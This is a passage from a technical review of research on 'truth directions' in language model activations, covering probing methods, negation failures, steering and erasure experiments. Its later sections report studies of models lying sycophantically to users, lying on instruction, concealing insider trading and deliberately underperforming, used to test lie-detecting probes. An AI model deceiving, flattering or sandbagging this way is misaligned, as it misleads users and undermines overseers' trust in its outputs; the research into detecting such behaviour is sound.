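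Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reported that two firms did not merge, the merger would be labelled false, so the figure may show only that denials cluster.

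Ravfogel and colleagues set out to explain a single truth direction that serves many subjects, but their miniature data contain only one relation between subjects and attributes. When they moved to natural sentences, they trained each small model on one relation at a time and left generalisation between relations to later work. Their account still suggests when a shared truth marker would improve prediction. If a writer who is wrong about geography is also more likely to be wrong about chemistry, a model can use its assessment of the writer's accuracy on the first subject to predict what they will write about the second. If errors cluster only within subjects, a separate marker for each subject would be just as useful. Researchers could find out which is the case by studying text, without looking inside a model.

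### Why training might leave separate mechanisms

The case for several mechanisms starts from what training measures. If text of kind k makes up a share f_k of the training data, and the model's average prediction error on it is L_k, training reduces

L = Σ f_k L_k

Geography and arithmetic each contribute a term to the training loss, and no term depends on whether the model represents its judgments about the two in the same format. If table lookup is the quickest way to reduce error on cities and digit rules are the quickest way to reduce it on sums, training will tend to produce both. The arithmetic rules that researchers have found in real models don't help with locating cities. The order in which the miniature model learned also supports this expectation, because each memorised fact reduced error immediately, whereas the shared code became useful only once many facts were in place.

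Training may still favour a common format, because a model has a limited number of weights and a common format might let it reuse the same machinery for several subjects and leave capacity for other things. This is the most natural argument for expecting unity, but it is hard to know how strong this preference is. Krestnikov looked for a preference for economy in a related setting by comparing false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models favoured compact rules, the share of correct answers should have risen as the false rule grew more complex. In the largest model tested, the share was 55.6% with 1 constant, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. The experiment concerned which answers a model prefers, not how it represents verdicts, but it is a reason not to assume that training always finds the economical solution.

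### Why mixed sentences might need a common code

Sentences that join claims about different subjects are a reason to expect a model to put its verdicts into a common format. To judge "Paris is in France and 7 is greater than 5", the model has to combine a verdict about geography with one about numbers. It could have a separate mechanism for each pair of subjects, but 20 subjects make 190 pairs, and each pair would need its own version of "and", "or" and "if". With a common format, the model would need only 20 translations, one for each subject, and one mechanism for each connective.

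This argument is about what would be efficient, not what any model has been found to do. It also supports less than it seems to, because the model may need the common format only late in the computation. Suppose that a model checks the claim about Paris by lookup and compares 7 with 5 by a separate rule. In a late layer, each procedure adds 1 to a running total if its claim is true and 0 if it is false. The model can then judge "and" by whether the total exceeds 1.5, and "or" by whether it exceeds 0.5. The two verdicts share a format only from the point where the model adds them. This model would be System B with an extra part for compound claims.

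Like System B's signal just before it answers, such a late code would count as a unified truth representation only if the model also used it outside true-or-false questions. Ordinary reasoning often combines claims about different subjects, but it may not require such a code. Someone planning to visit a shop in Paris needs to know where the shop is, that it closes at seven, and that it is now five. A model could work out that the shop is open by comparing five with seven, without also marking each claim as true. A marker becomes useful when the model has to handle claims it does not accept. For example, if a user says that the shop closes at four and a reliable website lists seven, the model has to keep the user's claim available for the conversation while excluding it from the plan.

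It is unclear how often training text makes such demands. People often write arguments in which one person rejects another's premise, but they rarely join a claim about a capital city to a comparison of numbers in one sentence. If a model develops a common marker for this purpose, a good place to look for it is text that requires the model to separate what someone claims from what the model should rely on, across several subjects at once.

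### Tarski's theorem and the limits of any probe

A different theoretical argument is that no truth direction can be perfect. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own complete definition of truth. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma applies the same reasoning to probes, using the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels this sentence true, the sentence is false, because its score is not FALSE. If the probe labels it false, the sentence is true, because its score is FALSE. The label is wrong in both cases, and the argument applies to any probe that the language can describe, linear or not.

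Jansma also tried the attack on a real model. He trained a simple probe on 120 labelled sentences run through Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores for paradoxical sentences were erratic. It handled "This sentence is written in English" well, so self-reference alone was not the problem. Jansma presents this as a toy demonstration, and the general argument does not depend on it.

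A perfect probe remains impossible even if sentences can have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Degrees do resolve "This sentence is not true". If the sentence has value x, it should also have value 1 − x, and x = ½ satisfies both. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", because any score below 0.5 makes it true, so it should score 1, and any other score makes it false, so it should score 0.

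None of this affects ordinary factual claims. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" does not mention a probe, so a probe could in principle label it correctly, along with every other claim in geography, chemistry or economics. A given probe will assign the paradoxical sentence some label, and an observer can see that the label is wrong, but this does not show that anything is wrong inside the model. Jansma accepts that probes remain useful, and notes that undecidable statements have not seriously held back mathematics. Uniformity comes in degrees, and a scheme loses very little of it by failing on sentences about the probe itself.

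The theorem also gives no reason to prefer several mechanisms to one. An observer who used a separate rule for each subject to read System B would still have a procedure for labelling sentences, and anyone who could describe that procedure could write a sentence that it would mislabel.

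## Early probing studies and the search for a single truth direction

Theory leaves open whether a trained model represents truth in one way or several. The early experiments on this question ran from December 2022 to July 2024. Their models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but the disputes over how to interpret a probe's successes and failures are still relevant.

### Contrast-consistent search

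Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without telling a probe which statements are true. People cannot supply labels for questions they can't answer, and a model's own answers may repeat human mistakes. They relied on logic instead. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they expected few other properties inside a model to have this structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

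1. Answer each question both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run both versions through the model and copy out the two activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from telling the two versions apart by their last word.
4. Train a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the sum of two losses.

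The losses for each pair are

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Here are some possible outputs for the pair about cats:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
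|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The method classifies a statement by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the method classifies "cats are mammals" as true. Swapping the two outputs lowers the average to 0.15 and reverses the classification, but the total loss stays the same. Neither loss depends on which statements are true, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, so a probe could not score below 50%.

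Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the questions, the average accuracy was 71.2% for contrast-consistent search, 67.2% for the models' own answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the six built like the GPT and LLaMA models, contrast-consistent search was about 62% accurate. The probes also worked on tasks unrelated to their training tasks, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that models may represent truth in the same way across tasks. But some of these tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, have little to do with factual claims.

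### A probe trained on labelled statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (April 2023), Azaria and Mitchell took the more direct approach of training a probe on statements with known truth values. They expected models to represent truth because it would help predict text. For example, a passage that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception.

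Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six subjects. For five of the subjects, they took facts from tables. A true statement paired an item with its own entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one paired it with another item's entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth subject, general scientific facts, ChatGPT generated true statements and their opposites, and two people checked them. To test whether a model's activations distinguish true from false statements in the same way across subjects, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the last-token activations for five subjects and tested it on the sixth. They repeated this with each subject held out in turn, using activations from five layers.

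The probe's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Two controls suggest that this accuracy came from the models' activations and not from the wording of the statements or the power of the probe. The same kind of probe scored only 54% on activations from BERT. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, the probe's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so it could not simply memorise the answers.

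The probe also tracked something other than a sentence's probability. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. The probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

### The replication on LLaMA 30b

In June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tried both methods on LLaMA 30b. For the supervised method, they used Azaria and Mitchell's statements plus 10,000 about capital cities, and kept the best of ten probes for each subject. The table gives accuracy on the held-out subject, using the best layer overall for Azaria and Mitchell's two models and the last layer for LLaMA 30b.

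| Held-out subject | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA 30b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | – | – | 97.0% |
| Cities | 81.3% | 92.2% | 86.7% |
| Scientific facts | 68.2% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Inventions | 72.7% | 89.4% | 78.1% |
| Elements | 62.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Companies | 81.2% | 86.6% | 72.2% |
| Animals | 60.6% | 77.7% | 72.2% |

Every figure is above chance, so something in the activations correlated with truth across subjects. The differences between subjects are compatible with a single truth marker, because a model would set that marker wrongly more often on subjects that its training text covered less. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that their models were trained on less text about elements and animals than about cities and companies. The score for capitals is also inflated, because that set overlaps heavily with the one on cities.

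Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, probes that had never trained on scientific facts or negations had an accuracy of .826 on the plain facts and .408 on the negated ones. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about .5. The probes did somewhat worse than that, as if their directions had partly reversed.

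They next trained probes on all the plain statements, including the scientific facts, together with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to .526. When they instead added negated scientific facts to the training data and tested the probes on negated statements about companies, accuracy rose from .555 to .567. They concluded that the probes had probably found some other property that coincides with truth in plain statements.

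Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its probes achieved a very low total loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was .968 for plain statements and .035 for negated ones, even though only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both the consistency and confidence losses because only one sentence in each pair contains it.

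Subtracting the averages should have prevented this. A linear probe would have trouble separating two groups with the same average, but the reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 units and could use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various other settings without success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a more general weakness, which is that subtracting averages removes the most conspicuous difference within the pairs, but the next most conspicuous one may not reflect knowledge either.

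### Why a probe may learn "true and commonly believed"

Claims that researchers can confidently label as true are nearly always commonly believed too, so nothing in the training would make a probe learn "true" rather than "true and commonly believed", or vice versa. Labelling errors can even favour the wrong property. Azaria and Mitchell's statements include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, not clearly true. If that claim is labelled "true", a probe that followed popular belief would match the label.

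Contrast-consistent search does without labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency can't isolate truth either. Let x be a claim and C the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and C) + Pr(not-x or not-C) = 1

A probe that gave the first probability to x and the second to its negation would have no consistency loss.

To do this, however, the probe would have to score negated sentences by a different rule. Suppose it scored both sentences of a pair on whether they were "true and commonly believed". Few people have any belief about where Tiztoutine is, so "Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco" would score 0 even though it is true. Its negation would also score 0, and the consistency loss would be 1. Little-known truths could therefore reveal that a probe tracks this property. "Believed by most people" is harder to rule out where people do have an opinion, because someone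 who accepts a claim normally rejects its negation. A probe that tracked popular opinion would give consistent scores on both popular truths and popular errors. It might have found a single marker that the model uses in every subject, but that marker would indicate popular belief rather than truth.

### The geometry of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (October 2023), Marks and Tegmark returned to the problem with simpler, templated statements, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", along with Spanish-English translations, negations and compound claims. Truth and probability can diverge sharply. For example, LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia", which makes the sentence false. To separate truth from probability, Marks and Tegmark also had LLaMA-13B generate passages that ended in either its most likely next token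 or its 100th most likely.

They also changed how the probe finds its direction. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, looks for the line that best separates the training examples. A difference-in-means probe, which they called a mass-mean probe, takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

An invented example with two-number activations shows why this matters. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to the activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0). An unrelated property, such as whether a city is large, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2), equally often for true and false statements. The difference in means is (2, 0), which matches the direction of truth. But it classifies badly here because the unrelated property shifts activations along that direction twice as far as truth does. Logistic regression finds the direction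 (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated property and separates every example. It is the better classifier for this data, but it points 45 degrees away from the direction of truth and may fail on data with a different unrelated property.

The choice of method had a large effect on probe accuracy in LLaMA-13B. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations averaged 73% across the datasets with logistic regression, 86% with difference in means, and 84% with contrast-consistent search. The high score for contrast-consistent search suggests that its failure on LLaMA 30b was partly due to the details of that experiment. Some probes transferred very well between subjects. With every method, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers scored at least 95% on Spanish translations. Probes trained only on likely and unlikely text generally did poorly.

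Other directions did not match at all. The truth direction for cities was at right angles to the one for negated statements about cities, and the direction for "larger than" was nearly opposite to the one for "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations:

- The model has no truth direction, only directions for other properties that sometimes coincide with truth, such as the association between a city and its country.
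- It represents the truth of various types of statement separately, "without having a unified truth feature".
- It has a general truth direction along with other features that coincide with truth in some datasets and with falsehood in others, and probes pick up a mixture.

They leaned towards the explanation that the model has a general truth direction mixed with other features that correlate inconsistently with truth, partly because of their steering experiments. They showed LLaMA-13B a list of Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label, and changed the activations at the unlabelled statement's last word and full stop. When that statement was true, the model gave TRUE an average probability of 77% before the change, and their best intervention made it answer FALSE with 89% probability. They had derived the direction from statements about cities and the negations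 of those statements, so it also worked on a different subject. Making the same change at other statements in the list had no effect, which suggests that it did not simply push the model towards saying "FALSE".

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the model was still labeling a statement as true or false. System B also has a shared signal for that task, so the result does not show that LLaMA-13B would use the direction to give advice or draw an inference.

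The evidence against separate truth markers for different types of statement is also weaker than the evidence against having no marker at all. If plain and negated statements had unrelated markers, adding negated statements to the training data should not help steer plain ones. With difference-in-means directions, it did help make false statements seem true. The probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE started at −0.45, and rose to 0.25 with a direction from plain statements and to 0.43 with a direction from both kinds. But when the task was to make true statements seem false, the corresponding gap only went from 0.77 to 0.79. The combined directions also needed larger multiples to have their greatest effect, which by Marks and Tegmark's own measure indicates poorer alignment with the model's truth direction. They acknowledged that they were still uncertain which explanation was right.

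Many of their results also seemed to hold for LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and a later version of the paper covers LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. The marker was not always easier to locate in larger models. The two smaller LLaMA-2 models gathered information about a whole statement at its full stop, but the largest did so for statements about cities and not for Spanish translations. Always reading the full stop might therefore miss the marker for some subjects.

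In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association between words. "Zagreb" and "Japan" are weakly associated, whether the statement is "Zagreb is in Japan", which is false, or "Zagreb is not in Japan", which is true. A more abstract feature that coincides with truth in both cases becomes prominent only in later layers.

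### A general direction and one that depends on negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, expressed this pattern in an equation. They approximated the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that subject and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. The direction t_P reverses under negation.

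The equation explains how a probe can fail on negations even if the model has a general truth direction. Going from false to true changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in plain statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A difference-in-means probe trained only on plain statements will follow w = t_G + t_P. The gap it finds between true and false negated statements is then

w · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

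If the two directions have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is 1.2 times as long as t_G, the gap is negative and the probe tends to misclassify statements. In a case like this, one would expect a score below chance, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's .408 on negated facts.

Their second result fits too. If a share q of the training statements are negated, and half the statements in each form are true, a difference-in-means probe will follow

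t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P

Their 550 negated statements made up about 3% of the training data, so 93% of t_P remains in the formula. The formula does not describe their probes exactly, because the probes were neural networks, but so few negated statements would have done little to reduce their reliance on t_P. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, t_P disappears from the formula and only t_G remains. The drop in accuracy on negated facts therefore does not prove that the model lacks a shared truth marker. That test also changed the grammatical form of the statements, whereas the same probes had worked reasonably well on new subjects.

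But the equation can't prove that there is a single truth direction either. Suppose plain statements had a truth direction u and negated ones had an unrelated direction v. The equation would fit just as well with t_G = ½(u + v) and t_P = ½(u − v), and t_G would only be the average of two separate directions.

The better evidence comes from statements not used to find t_G. Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B, and their trained classifier, which used t_G and an adjustment for negation, scored 94% on held-out topics. A t_G learned only from plain and negated English statements also separated true from false in German translations and in claims joined by "and" or "or". On the joined claims, a direction learned from both plain and negated statements did better than one learned from plain statements alone.

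The classifier was also 94% accurate on replies the model gave in role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent concealing termites from a buyer. This figure covers the 104 of 208 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies. A similar pair of directions appeared in other models, including Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

Bürger and colleagues also found subject-specific signals. After they removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from the remaining city data did not work on other subjects. LLaMA3-8B seems to have both a shared direction and local features that coincide with truth in one subject. The study covered only a limited range of statements and scenarios, which later studies widened, and it did not test whether changing either direction would affect what the model wrote. It also did not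 explain why training would produce a shared direction, a question Ravfogel and colleagues took up in 2025 with their small model.

### What a failed probe can mean

When a probe separates true from false statements about cities but fails on negated statements, the model may have no marker of truth common to both. Or it may have one that the probe missed, because another feature correlated with truth in the training data, the training method skewed the probe's direction, or the marker was at a different layer or token. The model also may not have learned the facts in the test.

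When a probe fails on a new subject, researchers can check whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge by training another probe on that subject. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on each test set to see how well a linear probe could do at best. If the new probe also fails, the statements may be too obscure for the model, or a linear probe may be unable to detect what the model knows. If it succeeds, the activations contain something that coincides with truth in that subject, though it may or may not be the same marker as in other subjects.

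The next step is to improve the original probe by balancing its training data, trying difference in means, and reading other layers, without using any labels from the subject where it failed. If an improved probe works on that subject, the original probe caused the earlier failure. The wider the range of probes that fail, the less likely a shared marker becomes. Levinstein and Herrmann tried three late layers of LLaMA 30b and two training mixtures in which plain statements far outnumbered negated ones, which is too narrow a search to show that the model had no shared marker.

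## Truth directions shared across subjects and directions specific to one

From 2025 onward, researchers looked for truth directions in larger models, and in claims about fiction, logic and ethics as well as cities and animals. In the broadest of these studies, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase argue that a single model has some truth directions that work in every subject, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. If so, a probe that fails on a new subject may have missed a shared direction, and a probe that succeeds doesn't show that the model lacks subject-specific ones.

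### Negation in weaker and stronger models

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements, and Bürger and colleagues used an equation to explain how unbalanced training data could cause such a failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the cause was the model rather than the training data. Using eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained probes on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

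In Llama-2-7B, the probes did not beat chance on any of the six topics. They did so on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only learned to predict text, and on all six in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues concluded that weaker models represent truth inconsistently, and that simple probes will find a truth direction if the model has a distinct one. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements, while probes on the model with its trained weights scored 1.0, so the latter detected something the model had learned.

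This trend doesn't show that weak models lack a common marker of truth. Bao and colleagues used a lenient threshold, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and these probes were trained only on plain statements. Under Bürger and colleagues' equation, a weaker model might still have a general direction, but one shorter than the direction that reverses under negation. Bao and colleagues also probed each model at a single layer, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that success on negations can depend on the layer.

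### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 claims of each of four kinds, half of them true:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".
- Logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C".
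- Fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".

The fifth kind, ethical, consisted of 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset. In each, a user describes an action and the assistant calls it wrong or not wrong.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, recorded its answers, and asked again with a fictional expert's biography and preferred answer attached. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For comparison, they used cases in which the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model repeated it. Because the model agreed with the user in both cases, a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been confident.

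For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. They counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but not to the lies.

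| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | The two kinds of lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

The researchers trained one probe on all of these datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best single probe. They concluded that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it.

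Transfer among the five kinds is a best case, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that transferred best among them. Still, it is striking that probes could transfer between empirical and fictional truths. Statements about Frodo describe events that never happened, so a direction that works for both kinds marks something closer to "correct according to the relevant source" than to "true of the world".

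### Two ways to read the failures on lying

The result on sycophantic lying can be explained without assuming that the model lies. When someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is D, a reasonable listener who is unsure may come to believe it. If the model also comes to treat D as correct, it isn't lying, and a truth probe that scores its new answer as highly as an unchanged one is accurate. Confident answers changed less often, which fits this explanation but would also fit a model that flatters users only when it is unsure of its own answer. The near-perfect probe trained on sycophantic lying doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it might be detecting only that the answer differs from the one the model would have given without the user's suggestion.

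The expectation-inverted probe scored low partly because of its labels. It learned to score true statements as lies, so its AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary truths would be 0.72 with its sign reversed, which shows that it had picked up something about literal truth. In the reverse test, a probe that detected only literal truth should have scored close to 0 on the inverted data, and one that detected only compliance with the user's request close to 1. The actual score of about 0.55 suggests that the instruction disrupted the signal the probes relied on, at least at the layer tested.

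The joint probe had to give higher scores to true statements in the five ordinary datasets and to false statements in the inverted one. A marker of literal truth would give the wrong scores on the inverted dataset, so the joint direction must depend on context in some way. It is better described as a direction for honesty than as one for truth.

### How a joint probe can succeed with nothing shared

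A joint probe might only be adding up separate signals, as in the earlier case of System B. To put numbers on this, suppose that the activation for a true claim about a subject is v and the activation for a false one is −v, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. A probe that calls a claim true when w · x is positive is then right with probability

Φ(w · v / |w|)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Give three subjects directions with nothing in common: v₁ = (3, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 3, 0) and v₃ = (0, 0, 3). In a second version, every subject also has a fourth coordinate of 1, which is a weak common truth marker.

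| Probe | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, nothing shared | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| v₁ + v₂, nothing shared | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50% |
| v₁ + v₂, with the shared coordinate | 99.0% | 99.0% | 66.5% |

The joint probe v₁ + v₂ does almost as well on each of its two training subjects as a probe trained on that subject alone would, whether or not the subjects share a truth direction. Only a test on subject 3, which was left out of training, can distinguish the two cases.

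More training subjects would make the difference clearer. If a probe adds up the directions of n subjects that have the shared coordinate, its accuracy on a new subject is

Φ(√(n / (n + 9)))

The probe's accuracy on a new subject is 66.5% after training on two subjects and 76.6% after ten, and it approaches 84.1% as n grows, because the subject-specific parts point in different directions while the shared part adds up. Without the shared coordinate, accuracy on a new subject stays at 50% however many subjects the probe trains on. Real data show a roughly similar rise. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well.

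### Results on unseen subjects

Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on both kinds of lying and don't report a version that leaves out only one. In their closest test, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lying in Llama-3.3-70B. The joint probe did well on three existing benchmarks in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms, or lies while playing a role. They seem not to have trained it on these benchmarks, so its scores there are better evidence of a shared truth direction than its scores on the other datasets.

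Bao and colleagues offer stronger evidence of a shared direction for ordinary facts. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 55.3% of the answers they sampled from the model were correct. The probe classified about 80% of the answers as correct, and 64.1% of those were, which implies that only about 20% of the remaining answers were correct. Since the probe was trained on statements about topics such as animals and chemical elements, its success with trivia is hard to explain if every subject has its own separate truth direction. Bao and colleagues note that the probe may track widely accepted beliefs as well as facts, and they did not test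 whether the model uses the direction.

The same probes also worked when the relevant information was in the prompt instead of the model's weights. They could distinguish right from wrong answers about a passage and faithful from unfaithful summaries of a news article. When some of the worked examples in an MMLU prompt had wrong answers, the scores barely changed, so they seemed to depend on the final answer and not the general reliability of the text.

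The consistent truth directions that Mendozza and Søgaard found after training on diverse data could also be sums like v₁ + v₂. They counted transfer between datasets towards coherence, which was only moderate. Their most encouraging results came from single attention heads. A head typically outputs around a hundred numbers, while a layer's whole activation has thousands, so a probe on one head can add up fewer unrelated signals. A hundred numbers could still hold separate directions for dozens of subjects.

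A perfect score on an unseen subject can mislead if the examples share more than their truth values. The probes in *Rift* (2026) learned to tell honest answers from lies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and were then tested on the other two, science and history. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies shared a surface template, and *Rift* cautions that the probes may have learned that template instead of deception. A stricter test would change the form of the lie as well as its subject.

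### Why directions at right angles can still agree

Some researchers have compared the directions themselves instead of testing probes on new data. Azizian and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, but this may not mean that the markers are separate. In the worked example above, directions at right angles have nothing in common because the noise is the same in every coordinate. In the real activations that Ying and colleagues studied, however, nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they do affect the angle between two probes.

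Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with a variance of 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Take the probes w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that match and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.98. But the second coordinate barely changes from one statement to the next, so both probes rank statements almost entirely by the first. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by the variation in the test data:

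similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For the two probes above, this gives (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98, the opposite verdict.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and classified it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely matched would also do well. The measure describes how closely two probes agree but not why. Still, it shows that a right angle between two truth directions is poor evidence that a model keeps separate markers of truth.

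### Erasing truth directions

Erasing a truth direction from the activations is another way to test whether subjects share it. If every subject relied only on that direction, probes would fall to chance on all of them. If each subject had only its own direction, erasing one would not affect probes on the others.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first five directions all worked across the datasets, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. After removing these and further directions that groups of datasets shared, they trained new probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes were accurate on the dataset they were trained on and close to chance on the others.

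These single-dataset directions show that the activations contain information about truth that is specific to one kind of claim. That information might be a separate truth marker or only a local feature that coincides with truth. The five joint directions are weaker evidence that subjects share truth directions than their number suggests. If each subject had two truth directions of its own, one joint direction could be the sum of every subject's first direction, and another the sum of every subject's second. The two sums would be at right angles, and both would work on every training subject.

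In their other experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from recovering a chosen label. They erased one of the five kinds of truth at a time and trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the erased kind did no better than chance. Probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on new examples of their own kind, which rules out a single direction carrying all the information about truth. But many of these probes now transferred to some kinds and failed completely on others.

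That pattern is also evidence against purely private markers, because with those, erasing one kind of truth would have made no difference to transfer between two others. Most likely, three or more kinds share some directions, and erasure removed some of what they shared. However, as the authors warn, a new probe may fail to transfer because it settled on a narrow direction when a broader one was still available. They also fitted a model in which any group of datasets could share directions, and it gave the most weight to groups of three to six. This estimate assumes that a probe's score is the sum of contributions from the parts it shares with the test data, so it supports partial sharing without showing how much there is.

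### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by the information it carries, so their probes and erasures don't address Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. To test that, they steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they took the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

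log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

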